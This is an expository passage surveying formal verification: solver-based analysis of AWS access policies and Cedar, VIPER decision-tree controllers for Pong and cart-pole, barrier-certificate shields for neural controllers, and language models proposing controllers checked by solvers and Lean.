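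For 64 per cent of the 165 complicated policies, the analyzer returned at most a fifth of the possible findings. The average time per finding was less than 430 milliseconds for every policy except one, which averaged 2.3 seconds. These figures don't measure whether customers judge the findings correctly, which depends on how well people read formal statements.

A summary can also omit an important distinction. For the lecturer's repaired policy, a list of who can read cs240 would contain students and teaching assistants, which looks right unless the list also separates the exam from the answers. A summary doesn't prompt readers to notice missing access either. When a finding reveals unwanted access, somebody has to change the policy. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, by D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, presents a method that generates a more restrictive version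 of a given policy.

### Several policies at once

A single policy often doesn't determine whether a request succeeds. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a role called Ace, in account 111, that tries to read a bucket in account 222. The bucket's policy allows account 111 but doesn't name Ace. If Ace has no policy of its own, AWS refuses the request. If Ace has a policy that allows the read, the request succeeds, because account 111 has passed its permission on to Ace.

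Zelkova analyses one policy at a time, and in both cases it finds that the bucket's policy doesn't allow Ace. Requiring both policies to allow Ace would therefore give the wrong answer in the second case. Barnett and colleagues built a tool that uses Zelkova for each policy but handles delegation separately. The tool checks both whether the bucket's policy allows Ace and whether it allows account 111.

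Barnett and colleagues checked whether their formulas match the software that grants access by running test cases through the formulas, the real authorization engine and a program they had written by hand from AWS's documentation. The corner cases they found led AWS to correct the documentation. Before that, a customer could have read both the policy and the documentation carefully and still been wrong about who had access.

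### Speed and the trouble with wildcards

In 2018 AWS ran Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. On a million randomly chosen questions, it answered 99 per cent within 160 milliseconds, including the time to translate the policies. Use of solvers at AWS has since grown. In *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale* (2023), Whalen reports more than a billion solver calls a day, including checks on code and hardware. The University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* puts a single solver, cvc5, at about a billion calls a day across several Amazon products. Zelkova sends each question to several solvers at once and takes the first answer, so the number of calls is higher than the number of questions.

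These speeds are surprising because the underlying problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems in earlier sections. The difficulty comes from wildcards in names. Zelkova can translate a pattern with one or two asterisks into simple conditions. For example, `cs2*/Exam*` matches names that begin with "cs2" and contain "/Exam". For `a*b*c*d`, the same approach would require a name that begins with "a", contains "b" and "c", and ends with "d". That would wrongly accept "acbd", where "c" comes before "b".

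For such patterns Zelkova uses regular expressions, a more powerful notation, but general-purpose solvers cannot always handle them. Backes and colleagues found that neither Z3 nor CVC4 could determine whether any text matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`, where `*` stands for any text. None does, because the second pattern requires one b fewer. AWS wrote its own extension of Z3 for these cases. It was the fastest solver on only 525 of two million sampled checks, but the others would often never have finished those checks.

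Zelkova returns "unknown" if no solver finishes in time or the policy contains something it can't translate. A service that blocks public access then risks either leaving a public bucket open or shutting out people who should have access.

### A language designed for analysis

Zelkova's developers had to work with the existing AWS policy language. Cedar is a newer AWS language that software developers use to write access rules for their own applications, and its designers could leave out features that make analysis hard. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a language with no general loops and only basic text matching. A policy can search for something only by checking whether it belongs to a set or a group. Rego, a popular alternative, allows recursive rules and is based on Datalog, a language for which no algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs are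 equivalent.

Cedar allows teams inside other teams, but a team can't be inside itself, even indirectly. Unless the solver is given this constraint, it may return an impossible counterexample in which team A belongs to B and B belongs to A. Adding the rule "for every team, the team is not inside itself" would make the problem undecidable, because "for every" ranges over an unlimited number of possible teams.

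Cedar's designers avoided this by stating the rules only for the users, teams and resources that a given policy mentions, which are finite in number. If a policy mentions A and B, the translation states that neither is inside itself, and that if A is inside B, then A is also inside everything that contains B. These rules exclude the false counterexample in which A is inside B and B is inside A, because A would then be inside itself. Cutler and colleagues proved on paper that the translation is sound and complete and that the resulting questions are decidable. In 2024 they were still working on machine-checked proofs of soundness and completeness.

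Solver-based analysis can check whether a rewritten set of policies still allows the same requests. In a sample to-do application, one policy lets every user create lists and see the lists they own, and another forbids interns from creating lists. If a developer replaces both with a single policy that allows both actions for everyone except interns, the analysis returns a request from an intern, Aaron, to see his own lists, which the old policies allow but the new one denies. A check for public access would not have found this mistake, because the rewrite only removed access.

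Cedar's restrictions don't seem to rule out ordinary applications. Cutler and colleagues wrote Cedar policies for three applications, including two that the developers of a competing language had published as examples. They also translated AWS policies by hand without much trouble, but only a subset of an existing collection.

A proof of equivalence also depends on the application's list of possible actions. In a sample application for hosting code, two rules allow the actions "write" and "triage", and a developer can safely merge them into one. If someone later adds an action as a subtype of "write", the merged rule covers it but the original pair doesn't, so the two versions are no longer equivalent. The developer has to run the check again after such a change, but the check took an average of 75.1 milliseconds for the three sample applications.

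## Decision-tree controllers for Pong and cart-pole

A controller's mistakes carry over from one step to the next, unlike those of an access policy, which evaluates each request separately. If a Pong paddle moves the wrong way, it may still be in the wrong place ten steps later. A safety proof therefore needs a model of the system as well as the controller, as with the thermostat.

Many recent controllers are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) considered such networks too complex to verify efficiently. Their method, VIPER, copies the network's behaviour into a decision tree, which is then verified instead. They tested it mainly on Pong, the video game in which a paddle returns a ball, and on cart-pole,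 a standard exercise in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole balanced.

### Copying a network into a tree

The obvious way to copy a network is to record its games and train a tree to predict its actions. The tree will make small mistakes, however, and these lead to states that the network never reached, for which the tree has no examples. An earlier method, DAgger, avoids this problem by letting the tree play and labelling the states it reaches with the network's actions. VIPER adds a third step to each round:

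1. Play several games with the latest tree. (In the first round, the network plays.)
2. Label each state with the action the network would take, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from these data, choosing a state more often if a wrong action there would be costly.
4. Train a new tree on this set.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the best tree. The weight of a state $s$ in the third step is

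$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ and then following the network, and $V(s)$ is the reward to expect from following the network throughout. Suppose the ball is far away, so the best action is worth 5.0 points and the worst 4.9. The weight is 0.1. If the ball is about to pass the paddle, the worst action might be worth only 4.0, and VIPER would draw that state ten times as often.

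Bastani and colleagues use a corridor example to show that counting a policy's mistakes is a poor way to predict its reward. The full reward is down a turning near the left end, and a slightly smaller reward is at the right end. A policy that always goes left differs from the network only at the turning, but it misses the turning and earns nothing, while a policy that always goes right differs almost everywhere and earns nearly the full reward. They also prove that weighting mistakes by the reward they lose gives a better guarantee on the total reward, but the proof doesn't cover decision trees, so VIPER is a heuristic.

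The weighting makes the trees much smaller. On Atari Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score of 21, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger 3,459. Bastani and colleagues then measured the robustness of VIPER's tree at five random states, which took just under 3 seconds per state. DAgger's tree took 36 to 40 seconds per state.

For comparison, they checked a neural network at the same five states with the verifier Reluplex. Four checks took between 12 and 649 seconds, and the fifth hadn't finished after an hour. The tree is easier to verify than the network, but with 769 nodes, 385 of them leaves, it isn't much easier to read.

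### A proof that the ball always comes back

Bastani and colleagues had no equations for the motion in Atari Pong, so they couldn't prove that the tree would never lose. They built a simpler version in which a wall replaces the opponent. The ball bounces off the top, the sides and the paddle without losing speed, and the game ends if the paddle misses it at the bottom.

Five numbers describe the state: the ball's position $(x, y)$, its velocity $(v_x, v_y)$ and the position $x_p$ of the paddle's centre. The screen is 30 units wide and 20 high, the ball's vertical speed is between 1 and 2 units per step, and the paddle extends 4 units to each side of its centre. The player loses if

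$$y = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad |x - x_p| \ge 4$$

A game of Pong can go on forever, but a formula can describe only finitely many steps. Bastani and colleagues therefore prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps, a claim that applies again after each return. Forty steps are enough because a trip from top to bottom and back is 40 units long and the ball moves at least 1 unit per step. The claim must hold for every start in the upper half and every paddle position, since the paddle could be anywhere when the ball comes back up. If it does, the player never loses, because a ball that gets past the paddle never returns. This is a simple case of an invariant, the usual tool for proving safety over unlimited time.

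The tree and the game together are piecewise linear. The tree's thresholds and the edges of the screen and paddle divide the states into regions, and within each region the next state is a linear function of the current one. In mid-air, for example, $x$ becomes $x + v_x$ and $y$ becomes $y + v_y$, while the paddle moves by a fixed amount in the direction given by the leaf. Let $\phi_t$ be the formula that links the state at step $t$ to the one before it, and let $\psi_t$ mean that the ball is in the upper half at step $t$. To find a counterexample, the solver Z3 looks for 41 successive states that satisfy

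$$\psi_0 \wedge \phi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \phi_{40} \wedge \neg\psi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \neg\psi_{40}$$

This describes a ball that starts in the upper half, obeys the rules of motion and doesn't return in time. In practice, Bastani and colleagues simplified the question by starting with a falling ball and checking whether it ends up rising, since only the paddle can send a falling ball back up.

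The printed definition of $\phi_t$ has one rule for each region ("if the state is in region 1, then the next state is ...") but mistakenly joins the rules with "or" instead of "and". A rule is automatically true if the ball isn't in its region, so with "or" the formula would be true wherever the ball went next. A solver would then always find a false counterexample in which the ball jumps across the screen. Z3 proved the claim for repaired versions of the controller, so the program presumably used "and".

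### A losing start near the wall

VIPER produced a 31-node tree for the simplified Pong game, and the tree survived the maximum of 250 steps in each of 50 test games. The ball takes 20 to 40 steps to make a round trip, so the paddle must have returned it roughly 300 to 600 times without a miss. Z3 still found a starting position from which the tree loses. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it.

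A made-up rule shows how this can happen. Each test in the tree compares one number with a threshold, so the tree can't directly test whether the ball is to the right of the paddle. Suppose that when the ball is in the right-hand part of the screen, the tree moves the paddle right if $x_p \le 26.5$ and left otherwise, by 1 unit per step. A paddle at 25.6 then alternates between 25.6 and 26.6. At 26.6 it covers everything up to the wall at 30, but at 25.6 it reaches only 29.6. A ball that lands at 29.8 gets through if it arrives when the paddle is at 25.6. Few balls land that close to the wall, and the paddle stops half of those, so testing on random games could easily miss the fault.

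Bastani and colleagues examined the counterexample by hand and found two repairs. The first was to add a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in a region of states where the tree had chosen a clearly bad one. The second was to make the paddle 1 unit longer, half a unit at each end. In the made-up example, the longer paddle always reaches the wall because its centre never goes back as far as 25.5.

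After each repair they ran the solver again, and it proved that the controller never loses. Each check took less than 5 seconds. Rechecking was necessary because a new test at the top of a tree overrides every branch below it for the states it selects, and may cause a miss elsewhere.

The solver found a fault that had not appeared in 50 perfect games, but it didn't produce a repair. To fix the tree, people had to examine the counterexample and work out which of the tree's choices had caused the miss. Reading the tree alone might not have been enough, even with only 31 nodes, because the miss depends on how the ball and paddle move over many steps, and the tree specifies only the choice at each step. Bastani and colleagues left automatic repair to future work.

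The original neural network did not lose from this start, so copying it into a tree may have introduced the fault. But the network isn't necessarily safer than the tree, because it may lose from other starts, and Bastani and colleagues had no way to find out whether it does.

Of the two repairs, the extra test changes the controller, while the longer paddle changes the game and leaves the 31-node tree as it was. That tree can lose with the original paddle but provably never loses with the longer one. The property "never loses" therefore depends on both the tree and the game, and the model of the game is part of the specification.

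### What the proofs assume

The paper reports a provably robust policy for Atari Pong, one that provably never loses the simplified game, and a provably stable one for cart-pole. It also proves a safety property for a second cart-pole controller. These results rest on very different models:

| Controller | What the solver proved | Model of the motion |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Pong, after repair | The player never loses | Exact rules of the simplified game |
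| Cart-pole, moving right | The pole stays up for 10 steps | Linear approximation |
| Cart-pole, balancing | The system settles upright if it starts close enough | Degree-5 polynomial approximation |
| Atari Pong | Small changes to five given states do not alter the action | None |

The first cart-pole controller has to keep the pole up while the cart moves to the right. A tree with a single test achieved a perfect score of 200 steps. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that the pole never falls, but the true equations contain sines and cosines, and they had no invariant that would cover unlimited time. They replaced the equations with linear ones, which are accurate while the pole is nearly upright, and limited the proof to ten steps, or 0.2 seconds in the standard version of cart-pole. Z3 finished in 1.5 seconds. The proof doesn't bound the error of the linear equations, so it holds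 only for the linear system.

Stability is a stronger requirement. The system must settle at its goal, which here is the pole upright and the cart at rest in the centre. The first tree trained for this task had a perfect score but wasn't stable, because the reward required only that the pole stay above a certain height. Bastani and colleagues trained another tree by copying a classical controller, which needs a model of the cart. They then looked for a function that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the system moves. Such a function is like the height of a marble in a bowl, which keeps falling until the marble rests at the bottom.

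An optimizer found a suitable function in 3.9 seconds. According to the paper, the proof covers every start in which the position, velocity, angle and angular velocity are all within 0.03 of zero (less than 2 degrees for the angle). The function describes only the leaf that controls the system near the goal. Applying the result to the whole tree also requires checking that the system never enters another leaf's region on its way to the goal, which a decrease in the function's value doesn't guarantee by itself.

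The Atari result concerns only the tree. At each of the five states, the action stayed the same as long as no feature changed by more than a set limit, which ranged from 0.5 to 2.8 across the states. This doesn't show that the action was right, and a good Pong player has to change direction somewhere. For a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and earned almost as much reward as the network, but Bastani and colleagues reported no proof about it.

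Someone therefore has to judge whether the model matches the real system, and a solver can't do this from the formula. An engineer can test the model against measurements or read its equations, which for cart-pole fit on a few lines. If the equations leave out friction that the real cart has, even a correct proof about the tree may not apply to that cart.

### Beyond ten steps

Eight years later, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) tested in *VESPA* how much the ten-step limit had missed. They used VIPER to train 21 new trees for the standard cart-pole task, which also requires the cart to stay on a track of limited length. Three had almost perfect scores, and all three passed a ten-step check. But König and colleagues couldn't prove any of the 21 safe for 200 steps, or four seconds, and for 20 they found actual runs that failed within that time.

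One of the three high-scoring trees failed on only 12 of 100 million random starts. A thousand test games would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a start. A failure this rare hardly matters in a toy problem, but if all copies of a product together started up a million times a day, one would fail about every eight days.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* puts all the steps into one formula, which grows with each step, so longer proofs usually need a different method. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) compares the single formula with working through a few steps at a time, which is often more practical but may overestimate the set of states the system can reach.

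König and colleagues check the controller one time step at a time, beginning with a box that contains every allowed starting state. The tree's thresholds cut the box into pieces, each with a single action. The verifier moves each piece according to the equations of motion, encloses the result in a new box, and repeats. If no box contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe for the number of steps checked. The verifier also rounds every boundary outwards so that rounding errors in its arithmetic can't invalidate the proof.

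The new boxes are slightly too large, because a moved piece is rarely a perfect box. A box may therefore include an unsafe state that no real cart can reach. This verifier's safety proofs are reliable, but a violation it reports may be a false alarm, so König and colleagues also searched for actual failing games.

The number of boxes can also grow quickly. In the worst case, a tree with three leaves splits every box into three at each step, producing about 850 billion boxes after 25 steps. The real number is far smaller because most boxes cross few thresholds, but many of the cart-pole checks still ran out of memory before reaching 200 steps.

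VESPA also automates the repair that Bastani and colleagues did by hand. It traces each unsafe box back to earlier states, from which the controller might still recover, and starts half of the new training games there. The verifier then checks the retrained tree. On cart-pole, in trees first trained by another method, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with at least 85.2 for the same amount of retraining from ordinary starts. No tree was proved safe for 200 steps, and the average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500.

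The results were better for a task in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In 53 of 60 runs, VESPA ended with a tree that provably gets the car to the top within 200 steps from every allowed start. Retraining from ordinary starts achieved this in 46 runs.

All these checks cover the system's state only at the moments when the controller acts. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues pointed out in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (2023) that a system can break a rule between those moments. A drone could leave its safety corridor just after one check and return before the next. Their method computes a set containing every state the system passes through throughout each step. They used it to verify a drone controller with 177 nodes in less than seven minutes.

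Schilling and colleagues also proved that the general problem is much harder than checking a classifier. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a tree-controlled system is safe over unlimited time, even if each action only adds fixed amounts to the state. With a time limit, the problem is decidable but PSPACE-complete, like the wildcard problem in access policies. A controlled system has the loops and memory that a tree by itself lacks, because the controller acts repeatedly and the state carries information from one step to the next. The researchers use both to build a tree that imitates a simple computer.

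Ensembles can also act as controllers. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* groups similar states and uses Veritas, the tool developed to check ensembles' robustness, to answer the resulting questions about the trees.

### Trees small enough to read

Although the general problem is undecidable, Schilling and colleagues proved that one cart-pole controller is safe for unlimited time. The controller is a five-node decision tree that pushes left if the pole leans left by more than 0.014 radians or is falling left faster than 0.201 radians per second, and otherwise pushes right. The verifier showed that the pole's angle never exceeds 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees. This bound holds for unlimited time because the verifier eventually found no new combinations of angle and angular velocity.

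Anyone who reads the tree can see that it never tests the cart's position. Schilling and colleagues explain that this is why they could leave position out of the unlimited proof. It also means that nothing in the tree brings the cart back if it drifts along the track. The standard task ends when the cart goes too far, and the proof doesn't rule that out. Someone who saw only the result "balances the pole forever" might not think to ask about the track, but someone who read the tree's two tests would find the question hard to miss, because neither test mentions the cart.

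*dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) shrinks controllers so that people can read them. It starts with a controller computed from a full model of the environment, including the probability of each outcome. The user sets how much performance the smaller tree may lose, and the tool checks the finished tree against the model to confirm that the loss is within that limit.

In one example, a robot on a hillside grid has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and on each move it has a 10 per cent chance of sliding south instead. An exact tree for the best controller has 33 nodes. Leaving out decisions that can't affect the result, such as those for squares the robot never reaches, reduces this to 21. If the user accepts a success probability up to 0.001 below the best possible, a five-node tree is enough. It sends the robot up to the top edge, right to the far edge,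 then down. This route is slightly worse because the robot may slide into an obstacle on the way up, but the loss is proven to be no more than 0.001.

A very small tree can also indicate something about the task. When Kinská and colleagues allowed a loss of 0.01, nearly half of their benchmark problems needed only a single node, so one preferred action was good enough everywhere. An engineer who expected a subtle strategy might wonder whether the model or the goal leaves out something important. The proof would not show this, because it assumes that both are correct.

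In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) shrink trees without needing such a model. They count how often test games visit each node, remove the least visited nodes, and accept the change if the average reward doesn't fall too far. One pruning step reduced a cart-pole tree from eight leaves to six with no loss of performance. They measure readability by the number of leaves, but acknowledge that a larger tree may be easier to follow if its tests are more meaningful. They haven't yet tested the trees on readers.

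König and colleagues' results make clear a risk of this method. Ringer and Tokic note that some rarely visited nodes are crucial for a high reward, and their test is meant to keep these. But a branch that prevents a failure in one of every few million games will almost never affect the average reward, so the method may remove it. The smaller tree would be easier to read and perform just as well in tests, but it would be less safe. Where a model of the system exists, running a verifier on the pruned tree could reveal the failure.

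## Control programs synthesized together with a safety proof

VIPER trains a tree first and verifies it afterwards, so if the check fails, people have to repair the tree. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) search for a program and its proof together, and accept a program only once it has a proof. The original neural network stays in use, and the verified program runs beside it, taking over only when the network's next action would move the system outside the region the proof covers. The combined system is provably safe, although nobody has read or verified the network.

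### Imitating the network with a short program

The main example is a pendulum balanced upside down, as in a Segway. Its state is its angle $\eta$ and angular velocity $\omega$, and the controller chooses how hard to push. The pendulum starts within 20 degrees of upright and must never reach 90 degrees. Zhu and colleagues first train a neural network to balance it, using ordinary reinforcement learning.

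The user then supplies a template, which is a program with blanks in place of its numbers:

$$a = \theta_1\eta + \theta_2\omega$$

A search chooses the two missing numbers so that the program acts as much like the network as possible. It starts with both numbers at zero, runs the program in simulation, and compares the program's action with the network's in every state the program reaches. It then tries a small random change to the numbers and the opposite change, and moves towards whichever gives the closer match. Unsafe states carry a large penalty. For the pendulum, the search found $a = -12.05\eta - 5.87\omega$, which pushes against both the pendulum's lean and its motion.

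The network is useful even though the program is simple. When Zhu and colleagues limited the push to between −1 and 1, training the same template directly with reinforcement learning or random search did not produce a safe program. Training it to imitate a network produced one quickly.

### An invariant in one dimension

Bastani and colleagues' ten-step cart-pole proof lacked an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system cannot leave in one step. Because the system starts inside the set and no step takes it out, it stays inside forever.

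Suppose a trolley on a track is unsafe if it goes more than 2 metres from the centre. At each step the controller moves it by $a$, so its next position is $x + a$. The program $a = -0.5x$ makes the next position $0.5x$. If the trolley starts somewhere between 1 and 1.5, the candidates for an invariant include:

| Set of positions | Contains every start? | Excludes every unsafe position? | Impossible to leave in one step? |
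|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.2 | no (1.4 is missing) | yes | yes |
| −3 to 3 | yes | no (2.5 is inside) | yes |
| 1 to 2 | yes | yes | no (1 leads to 0.5) |
| −1.5 to 1.5 | yes | yes | yes |

The set from 1 to 2 fails even though the trolley is in no danger. Failing to find an invariant therefore doesn't prove that a controller is unsafe.

Listing sets by hand is impractical for a real system, so Zhu and colleagues look for a polynomial $E$ that is zero or negative exactly on the invariant. Engineers call it a barrier certificate. It must satisfy

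$$\begin{aligned}
E(s) &\le 0 && \text{for every starting state } s\\
E(s) &> 0 && \text{for every unsafe state } s\\
E(s') &\le E(s) && \text{whenever } s' \text{ follows } s
\end{aligned}$$

For the trolley, $E(x) = x^2 - 2.25$ works. It is negative or zero from −1.5 to 1.5 and positive beyond 2, and each step lowers it by $0.75x^2$. In general, the user chooses the highest power that may appear, and an optimizer looks for the coefficients.

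### New branches for uncovered starts

A single linear program often can't be proved safe from every starting state. Zhu and colleagues illustrate their solution with the Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a weight on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. Position $x$ starts between −2.5 and 2.5, velocity $y$ starts between −2 and 2, and both must stay between −5 and 5.

The algorithm picks a starting state that no invariant covers yet and tries to find a program and an invariant for the whole set of starts. If it fails, it halves the size of the region around that state and tries again. For the oscillator, it first found the program $0.39x - 1.41y$ with an invariant that left out the start $x = 2.249$, $y = 2$. It treated this start as a counterexample and found a second program, $0.88x - 2.34y$, whose invariant covers it. Together the two invariants cover all the starts, and the result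 is a program with two branches:

1. If $E_1(x,y) \le 0$, apply $0.39x - 1.41y$.
2. Otherwise, if $E_2(x,y) \le 0$, apply $0.88x - 2.34y$.
3. Otherwise, abort.

Under the first program, the system never leaves the first invariant. Under the second program, it either stays in the second invariant or enters the first, where the first program takes over. So the "abort" line never runs, provided the system behaves like the model.

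This is counterexample-guided synthesis, like the loop that repaired the security classifiers, but here a counterexample is only a starting state that no proof covers, and it may be safe. The regions can also keep shrinking, so the algorithm isn't guaranteed to finish.

The finished program is short but only partly readable. A reader can see what each branch does, but the condition for choosing the first branch is a fourth-degree polynomial with a dozen terms.

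### The shield

At each step, the shield uses the model to predict the next state under the network's action. If that state is inside the invariant, the shield allows the action. Otherwise it applies the verified program's action, which cannot take the system outside the invariant.

A small invariant is as safe as a large one, but it makes the shield override the network more often. Suppose the trolley is at 1.2 and the network's action would move it to 1.7. With the invariant from −1.5 to 1.5, the shield rejects this action and uses the program's, which moves the trolley to 0.6. But 1.7 is a safe position, and with the larger invariant from −2 to 2, the shield would have allowed the network's action.

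Zhu and colleagues tested 15 systems with 2 to 18 state variables. Each network ran 1,000 times for 5,000 steps, with and without the shield. These are six of the results:

| System | State variables | Runs in which the network alone failed | Program branches | Synthesis time | Steps overridden | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | 4 | 0 | 1 | 41 s | 0 | 8.7% |
| Pendulum, 23-degree limit | 2 | 60 | 3 | 1,107 s | 0.0013% | 9.7% |
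| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 4 | 998 s | 0.036% | 5.6% |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 1 | 185 s | 0.0047% | 4.7% |
| Platoon of eight cars | 16 | 40 | 1 | 1,217 s | 0.022% | 6.1% |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 1 | 618 s | 1.9% | 21.3% |

The shield prevented every failure. On seven of the 15 systems, the network never failed and the shield never intervened, so the proof added assurance without changing the system's behaviour. The cart-pole result is stronger in one respect than the unlimited-time proof for the five-node tree, because the specification also requires the cart to stay within 0.3 metres of the centre.

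The oscillator with a filter had by far the most interventions, and about a quarter of them were unnecessary. In the platoon, every intervention occurred in an unsafe state. The network often took another unsafe action right after a correction, so the program had to intervene several times in a row.

The verified program could also run alone, but cart-pole then took an average of 1,913 steps to settle, compared with 681 for the shielded network. The safety proof guarantees that the pole stays up, but the shielded network's faster settling was shown only in simulations.

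### What can break the guarantee

The proof depends on the equations of motion. Zhu and colleagues calculate each next state by adding the current rate of change multiplied by 0.01 seconds, and they note that this can be inaccurate for highly nonlinear systems. For the pendulum, they also replace functions such as sine with polynomials. Gravity pulls a leaning pendulum over in proportion to the sine of its angle. A cubic approximation to the sine is 7.5 per cent too low at 90 degrees, so a model that used it would make the pendulum fall more slowly than a real one. At 30 degrees the error is less than a tenth of a per cent, and the pendulum's invariant was much smaller than the permitted range, so this error may not matter in practice.

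A change in the system is a more obvious problem. When Zhu and colleagues made the pendulum 0.3 kilograms heavier, a network trained on the lighter one failed in 77 of 1,000 runs. Their tool produced a new shield in 581 seconds, while training a network of that size took at least 1,500. Keeping the proof separate from the network therefore saves time, but someone has to notice that the pendulum has become heavier, because until then the old shield still predicts the motion of the lighter one.

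The proof needs a bound on disturbances such as wind. If a gust can push the trolley by up to $D$ at each step, a trolley at the edge $r$ of its invariant may move to $0.5r + D$. This stays within $r$ only if $r$ is at least $2D$. Since $r$ can't exceed 2, the proof works only for gusts that push the trolley by at most 1 metre per step. A push of 1.2 metres could move a trolley from 2 to 2.2. The shield must also allow for the worst gust when it checks the network's action.

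Zhu and colleagues suggest estimating the bounds by fitting a normal distribution to observed disturbances. But a normal distribution is unbounded, so a disturbance can exceed any bound chosen this way. Values more than four standard deviations from the mean occur about once in 16,000 draws, or every two or three minutes at 100 steps per second. One such disturbance does no harm if the system is well inside the invariant, but near the edge it could push the system into a state where the verified program can only abort.

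The printed condition that $E$ never rises is also too strict for disturbances of this kind. When the trolley is where $E$ is lowest, almost any gust would raise $E$, so no polynomial could satisfy the condition. The proofs that include disturbances, such as one for a car on a curving road, presumably require only that each state inside the invariant is followed by another inside it.

The degree of the polynomial template also matters. The optimizer found no invariant for the pendulum within two hours using degree 2, but found one in 22.6 seconds using degree 4. Raising the degree to 8 cut interventions by about a quarter but made the shield slower to run. On the self-driving car, the extra running time rose from 7 to 27 per cent.

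Higher degrees soon become infeasible when there are many state variables. A polynomial of degree $d$ in $n$ variables has up to $\binom{n+d}{d}$ coefficients. At degree 4, this limit is 15 for the pendulum and 4,845 for the eight-car platoon. At degree 8, it rises to 735,471 for the platoon, and the search ran out of time.

Problems with numerical precision are harder to notice. The optimizer works with rounded numbers, and the Duffing example leaves little room for error. At the starting corner $x = -2.5$, $y = -2$, which only the first invariant covers, the printed polynomial comes to about −1.2. Its first coefficient, printed as 20.9, could be off by 0.05, which would change the total by almost 2. Zhu and colleagues check with the solver Z3 that the invariants cover every starting state, but a reader would need more digits than the paper prints to repeat the check.

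### A racing program with proved limits

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, by Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), also uses a network to guide the search for a program, but proves properties of the program alone. The program drives a car in TORCS, a racing simulator. Its template allows branches that each contain a PID controller, a standard device that responds to the current error, its recent total and its rate of change.

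The resulting acceleration program uses only two of the 29 sensors. It aims for an engine speed of 0.44 on the simulator's scale if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and 0.40 otherwise. The two branches are otherwise identical. A reader can see this at once, which isn't possible with the network and its three layers of 600 neurons.

Verma and colleagues proved two kinds of property:

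- If the car's position across the track has hardly changed over the last few readings (by less than 0.006 in total), the steering command changes by less than 0.11 from one step to the next. A similar bound holds for acceleration.
- If the sensor readings stay within their normal ranges, the steering command stays between −101.08 and 101.08, and the acceleration command between −54.53 and 53.03.

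They acknowledge that the second kind is not very useful in TORCS, because the simulator cuts off extreme commands. The program is also simple enough to check by hand. Putting the most extreme engine speeds into the acceleration formula gives a range of about −51.2 to 50.5, slightly narrower than the proved range.

Neither property guarantees that the car stays on the road. Proving that would require a model of the car and the track, which Verma and colleagues didn't use. A wrong equation of motion therefore can't invalidate their proofs, but the proofs cover much less than an invariant does. The evidence that the program drives well comes from races. It finished a lap of the easier track in 61.6 seconds, compared with 54.3 for the network, and it completed four unfamiliar tracks on which the network crashed.

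Without the template, twelve hours of search found no program that could finish a lap. In *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, Orfanos and Lelis (2023) avoid the search by training a very small network and translating it exactly into nested if-then-else statements with linear tests. Any proof about such a program also holds for the network. But each neuron adds a level of nesting, so a network with 440 hidden neurons, like the one for Zhu and colleagues' pendulum, would produce an impractically large program.

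### Controllers written by language models

Since 2025, researchers have also asked language models to choose the template and fill it in. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 systems with up to eight state variables. For 68 of them, the model had to write both a controller and a barrier certificate. Solvers then tried to prove that the system never enters the unsafe region, and returned counterexamples when a candidate failed. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 systems with a single prompt and 90 with retrieved examples and repeated feedback.

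A second language model can't easily replace the solver. *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes one model that turns a plain-language task into input for a control tool and another that checks the result. In longer exchanges, the checker sometimes accepted code that looked valid but was wrong, so the researchers limited exchanges to two rounds.

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, add limits on the controls and a stricter form of proof. One of their systems has two state variables and the equations

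$$\dot x_1 = x_2 + u_0, \qquad \dot x_2 = -0.3x_1 - 0.2(1+\cos x_1)x_2 - 0.1x_1^3 + u_1$$

The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). Neither control may exceed 1 in either direction. The language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed the controls $u_0 = -x_1/(1+x_1^2)$ and $u_1 = -x_2/(1+x_2^2)$, with the disc of radius 1 around the origin as the invariant. Four statements then need proof:

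1. The controls stay within their limits. (They never exceed 0.5.)
2. The invariant contains every start.
3. The invariant doesn't touch the unsafe disc, whose nearest point is 1.83 from the origin.
4. Everywhere on the edge of the invariant, the system moves inwards.

Solvers proved the first three. The fourth contains a cosine, and the only suitable solver ran out of time. The language model then wrote a proof for Lean, a program that checks formal mathematics. Lean rejected two attempts and accepted the third. The model could change only the proof, so it couldn't succeed by making the statement easier to prove.

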